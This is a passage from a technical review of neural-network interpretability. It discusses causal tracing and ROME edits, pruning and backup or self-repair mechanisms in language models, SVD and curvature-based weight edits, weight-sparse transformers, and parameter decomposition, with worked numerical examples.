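The researchers then used ROME, a method that adds a rank-one matrix to one MLP layer's output weights, to make the model give a false answer instead. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13).

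ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation to predict. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing or strengthening the original fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to predict, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noised prompt, the task most like tracing.

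Hase and colleagues largely accept that causal tracing was never meant to find the best layer to edit. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry a fact, and an edit in another layer can override that information because every layer adds to the same residual stream. They credit tracing with showing that MLP layers matter at the last word of the subject, where ROME also works best. Editing results therefore neither confirm nor refute a claim about where a fact is located. The experiments used short factual prompts and two older models. They compared edits with the locations of activations and did not test whether a learned weight mask would be a better guide.

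## Does removability show that a weight explains nothing?

The results on pruning and subnetworks seem to support a simple argument about which weights explain a network's behaviour:

1. Researchers can remove most of a network's weights with little change in its output.
2. If removing a weight does not change the output, the weight does no work.
3. So the few weights that remain explain the behaviour.

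Many networks can lose weights with little change in their average performance. But pruning can leave perplexity almost unchanged and still destroy particular abilities, such as recalling facts. Even if a weight explains nothing when removing it changes nothing at all, a small average change doesn't show that the weight explains nothing.

The second statement also leads to absurd conclusions when several different removals succeed. Suppose a network contains two subnetworks that share no weights, and each can produce the behaviour alone. Removing either one leaves the behaviour unchanged, so by the second statement no weight in the network contributes to it. Real cases are less extreme, but Bhaskar and colleagues searched one model repeatedly and found equally faithful circuits that shared only some of their edges.

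### Parts that cancel

Suppose a network has two parts, a and b, and its output is

y = 5 + 3a − 3b

On a certain input both parts are active, so a = b = 1. Removing a part sets its value to 0.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| a | 2 |
| b | 8 |
| a and b | 5 |

Removing both parts leaves the output at 5, but removing either one alone changes it by 3, so the first result doesn't show that both are unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which a set of parts counts as unimportant only if every combination of them can be removed, fully or partially, without changing the output. Parts a and b fail this test, so both are important.

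Someone who only wants to explain why the output is 5 on this input could reasonably leave both parts out. This causes a problem when explanations of different inputs have to fit together. On a second input, let a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is 8 and part a is needed. If the explanation of the first input includes neither part and the explanation of the second includes only a, the combined explanation includes only a. A network with a but not b outputs 8 on both inputs, which is wrong for the first. Under the stricter test, the explanation of the first input includes both parts, and the combined explanation correctly gives 5 and 8.

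Partial cancellation is common in language models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between what successive layers write to the residual stream. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. At that value, if the two vectors are equally long, the later layer cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

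Unlike b in the example, the later layer responds to the earlier one. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled the earlier layer's output, the later layer opposed that output more strongly. When they removed the earlier layer's output, the later layer's output pointed partly in the missing output's direction, especially in early layers. Removing the earlier layer can therefore change the model's output by less than that layer normally contributes.

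### Parts that duplicate each other

In a second example, the output is

y = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1 again. Either part can produce the full output, and having both adds nothing.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |

Testing parts a and b one at a time would suggest that neither contributes anything, although together they produce the whole effect. The stricter test is also inconclusive, because it counts each part as unimportant if the other stays. An explanation may include either part, and a method that favors fewer parts will pick one arbitrarily. Including both would also be accurate, but the explanation would be one part longer.

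*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of logic gates. One active input is enough to reproduce an OR gate's full effect, so a search can leave out the other. With an AND gate, or a gate that adds its inputs, leaving one out changes the result.

One remedy is to add parts as well as remove them. If both a and b are off, turning on either one raises the output from 0 to 1, so this test detects both. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, recommends combining the two kinds of test for this reason.

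In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) tested whether parameter decomposition would find known duplicates in a small transformer. They trained the transformer to copy a number from one position to the next, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers so that each layer had to learn to copy the number alone. Their decomposition, designed to find the parts needed on chosen inputs, left out many of the duplicated parts.

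They then looked for hidden duplicates in ordinary language models. They removed each part twice, once from the full model and once from a stripped-down version that kept only the parts the decomposition had marked as active. A duplicate hidden among the other parts would make up for the removal in the full model but not in the stripped-down one. They found no signs of duplicates in a decomposition for two lines of Python code, but some signs in a decomposition for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The test works only for parts whose removal barely affects the full model but clearly affects the stripped-down one, so it covers a small fraction of the parts.

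### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long discussed effects that would have happened even without one of their causes. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and one match is enough to start a fire. If only one of them had dropped a match, the fire would still have started, so it does not depend on either arsonist alone. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the parts in min(1, a + b) are another example.

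In preemption, one cause acts before another can. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her throw breaks the bottle, although Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Lewis recognised that a cause can fail his counterfactual test, and extended his account to chains of dependent events. *What caused what?* (2017) points out that timing distinguishes preemption from overdetermination, in which both rocks arrive together. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so researchers can check whether a second part was already active before they removed the first.

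Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that handles both. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) sets out the version that Halpern published in 2015. A set of variables X causes an outcome if changing X prevents the outcome while some other set of variables W is held at its actual values. X must also contain no unnecessary variables.

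In Suzy's case, W can be the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that stays fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause. For the arsonists, changing only one match does not prevent the fire, but changing both does, so the two matches together are the cause and each is part of it. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) uses the term more loosely and calls each arsonist an actual cause. On either usage, an explanation of min(1, a + b) has to mention both parts, so there is no need to choose one arbitrarily.

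The definition also separates parts that were responsible for an output from parts that would have produced it if something else had failed. Removing one part at a time doesn't reveal this difference, because neither removal changes the output. Mueller classifies backup behaviour in language models as preemption. As of 2024, nobody had shown a clear case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller notes that when several parts of a network support the same output, each usually contributes a measurable amount to it, so removing any one of them has some effect.

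### Backup behaviour in language models

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 Small. When the model is given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help it predict "Mary" by copying the name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names. The margin was originally 2.57, and removing the three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight other heads took over. Removing all eleven together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing the three and the eight separately and adding the effects.

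Gong and colleagues prove that measuring one part at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing, because removing either one has no effect. They therefore score each head by how much its effect grows when the three main heads are removed. When a known backup is randomly paired with another head, this score ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The method requires the main heads to be known already.

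In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a model with seven billion weights. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top prediction.

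When researchers replaced an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top prediction's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this kind of compensation, but this model was trained without it.

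McGrath and colleagues also give two small examples in which removing a part doesn't change the output. In both, a part x normally has the value u, a later part f responds to x, and the output is x + f.

- **Erasure:** f is always −x, so the output is 0 whether or not x is present.
- **Self-repair:** f is 0 when x has its normal value and u when x is missing, so the output is always u.

A removal test gives the same result in both examples, although x supplies none of the final output in the first and all of it in the second.

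Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of individual attention heads on ordinary training text. They trace part of the self-repair to the rescaling of the residual stream before the model computes its logits, rather than to a backup taking over. Suppose one head supplies 0.5 of the correct token's logit of 10. Removing the head shortens the stream's vector, so the rescaling might multiply the remaining 9.5 by 1.02, giving 9.69. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Across many layers, this effect made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. Setting a head's output to zero, as pruning does, can change the scale more than replacing it with the head's output on other text.

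Another part of the recovery comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head can also stop the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token.

It is unclear why networks behave this way, since a model in normal use never loses a head. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer may correct the errors that remain in the residual stream's current prediction. A later head would then do a job only when no earlier head had done it. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small support this idea, because they also copy names in other kinds of text and so do more than replace missing heads. Other heads do not seem to have backups, which suggests that the explanation is at best partial.

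Compensation can also weaken as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied the same name-copying task in six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. It compared the models at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the margin between the two names. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, so the margin ended slightly higher than it started. In the largest, with 12 billion, 0.38 of the loss remained.

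Much of the difference came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name. In the smallest model they subtract about 1.1 from the margin, and they subtract less once the copying heads are removed. In the largest model they subtract only 0.2 to begin with, so there is less to recover. The researchers also found less repair in larger models of another family, OPT. Yet larger models usually tolerate pruning better by general measures, so this kind of compensation is unlikely to be the main reason for their tolerance.

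### Four reasons why pruning can seem harmless

High sparsity with little loss of performance has at least four possible explanations. The network may contain duplicates of the removed mechanisms. The removed weights may have made small contributions that the network can do without. They may belong to mechanisms that the test inputs do not use. Or the remaining parts may change what they do and compensate for the removed weights.

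Three experiments on the pruned network would help tell these apart. The first is to hold the parts suspected of compensating at the activations they had before pruning. The second is to remove other parts too, such as suspected duplicates or backups. The third is to test the network on a much wider range of inputs.

| Explanation | Suspected parts held at original activations | Second group removed too | Wider range of inputs |
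|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate mechanisms | Still little damage | Much more damage than the sum of the two removals | Little damage wherever the duplicate works |
| Tolerance of small errors | Still little damage | Damage roughly adds up | Little damage on most inputs |
| Mechanisms unused on the test inputs | Still no damage | No more damage than removing the second group alone | Large damage on some inputs |
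| Compensation by what remains | Large damage | Much more damage than the sum of the two removals | Damage varies with how well the rest compensates |

The first experiment, unlike the second, can distinguish duplicates from backups. In min(1, a + b), part b is already active, so holding it at 1 while removing a leaves the output at 1. If b were a backup that became active only when a was missing, holding it at its original 0 would reduce the output to 0. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads in GPT-2 Small and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin between the names fell sharply.

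Small errors can cancel each other out. Suppose 10,000 parts each change the output by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Removing all of them changes nothing, and removing a random half typically changes the output by about 0.05. Removing only the 5,000 that push upwards changes it by 5. Under the strictest version of the any-combination rule, all these parts count as important, although each has almost no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that complete strictness would rule out some reasonable explanations. They suggest requiring an explanation to hold under the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice, but have no settled way to decide how strict this requirement should be.

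Published pruning results suggest that more than one explanation applies. Pruned models lose facts early, which is consistent with losing mechanisms that most test text does not use. LLaMA-7B's perplexity rises slowly between 20% and 40% sparsity, as it would if small errors were accumulating. At 90% sparsity, much of the remaining performance depends on further training. This is also a form of compensation, but training changes the remaining weights, whereas a backup head responds with its weights fixed. A sparsity figure alone does not show how much each explanation contributes.

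### What a small sufficient set can explain

The argument from removability is most convincing as a claim about compression. Every explanation leaves something out, and a few parts that reproduce a behaviour on new inputs are much easier to study than a whole network. Leaving out a dormant backup can even be correct. An account of how the bottle broke should mention Suzy's throw but can omit Billy's, which did not break it.

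Removal tests are also more useful than the worst cases suggest, because self-repair is often incomplete. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit studies mainly need to decide which parts are important, not exactly how important each one is. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when the network partly compensates for their removal. Removal tests are more likely to miss borderline parts, or parts tested on narrow sets of inputs where the repair may be complete.

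Masks trained on random networks show that a set of parts can be sufficient without being what the network used. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts of a trained language model that are enough to predict "her" in a sentence about a princess, but the prediction failed when they removed the most damaging combination of the other parts.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If someone wants to make a model forget a fact, deleting one set of weights that is sufficient to produce it may leave a duplicate or backup that still does. Vigouroux and Sharkey raise this concern about parameter decomposition, where a preference for few active parts could hide the other copies.

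A test that measures only the final output can also miss the steps that produce an intermediate result. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so survival does not depend on it, but the boulder is needed to explain the ducking. Mueller found a similar gap in an account of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. The account included a feature that promotes the next item but did not show where that feature came from. By measuring effects on the feature instead of on the final prediction, Mueller found earlier features that detect numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

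The result of a removal test also depends on how someone divides the network into parts. In 5 + 3a − 3b, the two parts are important when tested separately. A single part containing both contributes 3 − 3 = 0 on the first input, so removing all or some of it changes nothing. In min(1, a + b), a single part containing both is needed, and there is no arbitrary choice to make. Bushnaq and colleagues note that testing small pieces separately is stricter than testing the larger component that contains them. Merging parts is not a general solution, because a network treated as one part would be important on every input and explain nothing. Dividing the network into individual weights can also fail, because a removable piece, such as B in the matrix W, may be spread over all of them.

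## Single weights, singular directions and other units of analysis

How sparse a network looks depends on what one counts. A 100×100 matrix of ones has 10,000 nonzero entries, but it is a single rank-one piece, the outer product of the all-ones vector with itself. The 100×100 identity matrix has only 100 nonzero entries, but its rank is 100, so building it takes at least 100 rank-one pieces.

A change of coordinates can also make a matrix sparse. If we measure inputs and outputs along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), J performs the same computation but has only one nonzero entry, a 2. Pruning deletes entries in the original coordinates, so it cannot take advantage of this sparsity.

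The choice of units also limited *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which analyzed virtual weights, the connections between tokens, learned features and logits. About 48% of the virtual weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average, so a filter that kept every helpful one would leave far more weights than the original model has. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would help more than a better way of scoring virtual weights.

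### Singular vectors and bilinear layers

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one pieces:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

The directions vᵢ that the pieces read are perpendicular to each other, and so are the directions uᵢ that they write. The singular value σᵢ is the strength of piece i. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) splits into the pieces A and B from the first section, with singular values 4 and 2. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black reported that many singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices correspond to recognisable groups of related tokens.

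The SVD is a poor fit for superposition because a d-dimensional space has room for only d perpendicular directions. In the network that stores five features as evenly spaced arrows in two dimensions, the matrix that maps the features into this space has rank two, so its SVD has two pieces, each of which mixes several features. The two singular values are also equal, so any other pair of perpendicular directions would be just as valid.

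Nonlinearities are another obstacle to reading a network from its weights. A bilinear layer avoids the usual ones by applying two matrices to the same input and multiplying matching entries of the results:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Every output is then a sum of products such as x₁x₂, with coefficients that come directly from the weights. For any chosen output direction, these coefficients form a symmetric matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, and the output is

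Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

For example, x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)², so the product depends on two directions. Input along (1, 1) raises it, and input along (1, −1) lowers it.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found interpretable structure with few important eigenvectors in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that training with added noise or a penalty that shrinks the weights made the eigenvectors easier to interpret. Different outputs can have different eigenvectors, so the method can find more directions than the layer has dimensions, but it works only on networks built with bilinear layers.

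### Directions of high and low curvature

The SVD splits a matrix into rank-one pieces without using the inputs the network processes. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses data to choose the pieces. Like Optimal Brain Damage, it measures how sharply the loss curves, but along rank-one pieces of a matrix rather than single weights.

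For one token, let a be the activation that enters the matrix and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. The gradient along the piece uvᵀ is (u · g)(v · a). If the labels used to compute the loss come from the model's own predictions, the average square of this gradient estimates the curvature. If g and a are also roughly independent, the estimate splits into two factors:

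average of (u · g)² × average of (v · a)²

Merullo and colleagues take u from the eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ and v from those of the average of aaᵀ. The piece's curvature is then λμ, where λ and μ are the eigenvalues for u and v respectively.

The method edits a model by keeping the pieces with the highest curvature, in descending order, until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, and deleting the rest. If λ takes the values 3 and 1 and μ takes the values 4 and 1, the four pieces have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, so keeping 80% of the total means keeping the first two.

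The deleted directions mattered for reciting memorised text. Earlier research had linked memorised examples to high curvature, but it measured curvature on one example at a time. Different memorised passages depend on different directions. If a direction has a curvature of 100 on one passage in 10,000 and none on the others, its average is 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage has an average of 1. Averaging over many passages therefore puts the directions used for memorised text among the flattest.

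Recitation means reproducing the rest of a passage exactly. The table compares three ways of suppressing it in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. BalancedSubnet trains a mask over single weights, using examples of memorised text.

| What the edit removes | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Single weights (BalancedSubnet) | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
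| Pieces with small singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Pieces with low curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The mask over single weights worked much less well on the quotations, which came from a different source than its training examples. The other two edits were not trained on memorised text, although Merullo and colleagues used some to choose which layers to edit. The curvature edit had no clear advantage over the SVD edit in this model. It did better in a smaller version with one billion weights, where 27.7% of the quotations survived, compared with 39.6% after the SVD edit. It also did better in an image classifier trained with some wrong labels, which then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit.

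The low-curvature edit damaged some abilities more than others. OLMo-2 7B kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with a source in the prompt, but 74–86% on factual questions without a source and 66–74% on mathematics. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy changed little on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on naming a company's chief executive.

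When researchers prune single weights, models also lose facts early but can still use information in the prompt. A direction with low average curvature can therefore still have a function. Many such directions seem to be specialised for a few inputs, and averaging over all inputs hides their effect. However, the experiments tested large groups of directions, so they do not show that any single direction has a specific function.

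### Directions from individual gradients

To find out which inputs need a direction, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients from individual inputs before averaging them. Their method, L3D, runs the network on an input and compares the output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient G of the difference between the two outputs with respect to the weights. From many such gradients, it learns two maps that minimise

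‖G − V_out Λ V_in G‖ / ‖G‖

V_in converts each gradient into a list of scores, one for each learned direction. Λ keeps the largest scores, usually the top 10% in a batch, and sets the rest to zero. V_out rebuilds the gradient from the remaining scores. Each column of V_out is a direction in the space of weights and can involve several weight matrices. The directions need not be perpendicular.

| Network | Learned directions | Error in rebuilding gradients |
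|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Ten inputs combined through five hidden dimensions | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs | 5 | 32% |
| One attention layer of a small story-writing model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of an image classifier | 100 | 23% |

In the first three networks, which Chrisman and colleagues built as tests, each direction corresponded to one input. The second network computes fixed weighted sums of its inputs, and the directions recovered the coefficients well (r² = 0.92). In the story-writing model, one direction mainly affected the prediction of "you" after "Thank" and another the prediction of "a" after "Once upon", but 40% of the gradient remained unexplained.

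A gradient describes only small changes to the weights. In the earlier example min(1, a + b), with both parts active, a small change to either part has no effect, so neither appears in the gradient. L3D identifies directions to which the output is sensitive, but these directions do not add up to the network's weights, so L3D does not divide the weights into removable parts. Chrisman and colleagues could still move the weights along a direction to see which outputs changed. In the simplest network they could switch a feature off this way, but switching off a computation is harder in networks with several nonlinear layers.

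### Splitting a matrix into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, return to splitting one matrix into rank-one pieces. They require the pieces to have few connections instead of perpendicular directions. Writing activations as rows, they look for two matrices A and B that minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over sample activations h, with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together. Each piece, which they call a unit, reads through one column of A and writes through the matching row of B. The 100×100 matrix of ones needs one unit with 200 connections. The identity needs 100 units with two connections each. Finding the best factors is NP-hard, so the method alternates between improving A with B fixed and improving B with A fixed.

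In their main comparisons, Yan and colleagues replaced a single MLP matrix. On four tasks in GPT-2 Small, including choosing the right pronoun, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on the task. They replaced the other units with their average activations to test whether the top-ranked units were sufficient, and did the same to the top-ranked units to test whether they were necessary. At about the same loss, their method reached the same results with fewer connections than a transcoder or a variant of VPD, a learned decomposition of the weights. It also needed less than 1% as much data. The comparison is not a direct test of VPD as published, because the original version did not match the model closely enough to be included and Yan and colleagues changed what it was trained to reproduce.

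They found the same advantage in Qwen models of up to 27 billion weights. The largest, Qwen3.5-27B, is far bigger than the networks in most work of this kind, but the test replaced only one of its matrices, and errors can build up when a method replaces many. In GPT-2 Small, replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices at 68% sparsity gave a loss of 3.90 nats. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced this to 3.44.

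As controls, Yan and colleagues split GPT-2's MLP output matrix with an exact SVD and with random perpendicular directions. Both controls needed more connections than sparse factors for the same effect on the tasks. This is partly because a unit with no zero entries has 3,840 connections, one for each of the matrix's 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs. Having fewer connections makes a unit easier to trace, but doesn't show that it has a single function. Of six highly ranked units for a task about comparing numbers, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in ordinary text, and two to grammar or names.

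The choice of sample activations also matters. At 75% sparsity, factors computed from the weights alone were closer to the original matrix than factors fitted to activations (a relative error of 0.37, compared with 0.42), but the fitted factors gave a lower loss. The matrix entries therefore don't fully show which errors affect the model's predictions.

### Training a network to have few weights

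Another approach is to train a network so that single weights are meaningful from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and reduced the number gradually, usually over the first half of training. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if later steps made it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

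They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that could still do it when every node outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one place where a layer reads or writes an entry of the residual stream. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training data.

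The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key, so the last token takes information from the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value. This carries the type of mark forward and raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

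The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections in total, so someone could plausibly trace the circuit without knowing the task. In a circuit for closing nested lists, six channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing its task.

The list circuit allowed a stronger test of the explanation. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The complete sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

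Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same produced smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

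In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on short stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the masks could also produce circuits for tasks the model had never learned. In one nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun.

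In another test, Drori searched for a pronoun circuit 100 times, using only sentences that mentioned one man and one woman. In 77 searches, the circuit did well on such sentences. Many of these 77 circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. The failing circuits had evidently learned to use the wrong name. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

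Part of the problem is the final rescaling of the residual stream, which magnifies the few remaining nodes, much as it does in self-repair. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero. This usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. These results cast doubt on the masks, but not on sparse training itself.

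### Describing single weights

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests one weight at a time on ordinary text instead of searching for a circuit. It sets a weight to zero, records where the transformer's predictions change most, and gives those passages to a language model. The language model then writes up to 100 short computer functions, each of which marks the tokens where the weight should matter. One weight's function, for example, picks out the Python keywords "import" and "from".

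To score a function f, the test compares three increases in loss. Let Δ be the increase when the weight is zero everywhere, Δ_out the increase when it is zero only where f says it does not matter, and Δ_in the increase when it is zero only where f says it does. The score is the smaller of

1 − Δ_out/Δ and Δ_in/Δ

If Δ is 0.0010 nats, Δ_out is 0.0001 and Δ_in is 0.0008, the two values are 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and picks out no more than half of all tokens.

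The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. To pass in the last column, a weight needed a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

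The last column shows that without new text, about one in eight weights in the dense models would have appeared to have a describable role. The sparse models did much better, but even in the best one, 85% of the nonzero weights had no description that passed the strictest test. About a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss in the sparse models had a description that passed.

Some of the failures may come from the test. The functions can use only nearby tokens, so they cannot express a condition such as "the text refers to a person". Pass rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same. Even a function that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers, and its input weights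 have separate descriptions for numbers with one, two or three digits, but these descriptions do not explain what the network does with the numbers.

### From sparse networks to dense ones

We would expect the low rates in dense models if their mechanisms are spread over many weights, as J's single piece is spread over four entries. But a sparse network may have learned to do the same task in a different way from a dense one.

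Gao and colleagues connected sparse and dense models by training a sparse model with "bridges" that convert between its activations and those of an existing dense model. They also ran inputs through the first part of one model and the rest of the other, and trained the sparse model so that these mixed runs matched the dense model's predictions. They then changed one channel in the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single one. When they converted this change and applied it to the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a channel that marks lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect.

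These edits show that the dense model's activations contain the same information in a usable form, but its weights may compute that information differently, since different weights can produce the same activations. The shared failure on long lists is better evidence of a common mechanism because it follows from how the sparse model counts brackets, though a dense model could fail on long lists for another reason. The sparse model suggests a specific hypothesis, that an attention head averages over brackets, but researchers would still have to test it on the dense model's own weights.

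## Parameter components: writing the weights as a sum of mechanisms

Parameter decomposition works directly on the weights of a dense network. Braun and colleagues introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD treats all the network's weights as a single vector, θ, and looks for vectors P₁ to P_C that add up to it. Each of these vectors, called parameter components, is meant to hold the weights of one mechanism.

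Countless sets of vectors add up to θ, so Braun and colleagues make three demands:

- Faithfulness: the components sum to the network's weights.
- Minimality: on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each component has as low a rank as possible, added up over all its weight matrices.

A pruning mask keeps or deletes a whole weight, but several components can each contribute part of the same weight. In the matrix W from the first section, the top-right weight is 1, the sum of 2 from piece A and −1 from piece B. The singular value decomposition splits one matrix at a time, whereas a component has an entry for every weight in the network, so it can include parts of several attention heads and MLP layers. This is useful because training adjusts all the weights together, and nothing confines a mechanism to one layer.

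The first two demands alone would allow a useless decomposition. Someone could train a separate network for each task the original can do, use the weights of these new networks as components, and add a final component equal to θ minus all the others to make the sum correct. One component would then be enough for any input, yet none need resemble anything in the original network. Braun and colleagues exclude such cases with the any-combination rule, which also covers partial removal, since removing half of the final component would usually ruin the output. They assume that real networks contain mechanisms that add up in this way, a property they call parameter linearity, and regard whether this is true as a question for experiments.

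### Description length

Minimality and simplicity come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Recording how much each of C components contributed to the output on one input takes Cα bits, at α bits per contribution. If most contributions are zero, listing only the active components takes fewer bits, even with the log₂ C bits needed to identify each one. With 1,024 components and 8 bits per contribution, the complete list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of five active components takes 5 × (10 + 8) = 90 bits.

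A component of rank two needs two contributions but only one identifying number. The description length for an input is therefore

Σ (log₂ C + α · rank(P_c)), summing over the active components

where rank(P_c) is the total rank of component c over all the weight matrices. The first term gives the minimality demand and the second gives the simplicity demand.

The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces belong in the same component. With the numbers above, two active pieces take 36 bits as separate components and 26 bits as one. The merged component takes 26 bits even when only one piece is needed, while that piece alone would take 18. If the pieces are active together on 80 inputs and each is active alone on 10, merging them reduces the total from 3,240 bits to 2,600. If they are active together on 40 inputs and each is active alone on 30, merging them raises the total from 2,520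 bits to 2,600.

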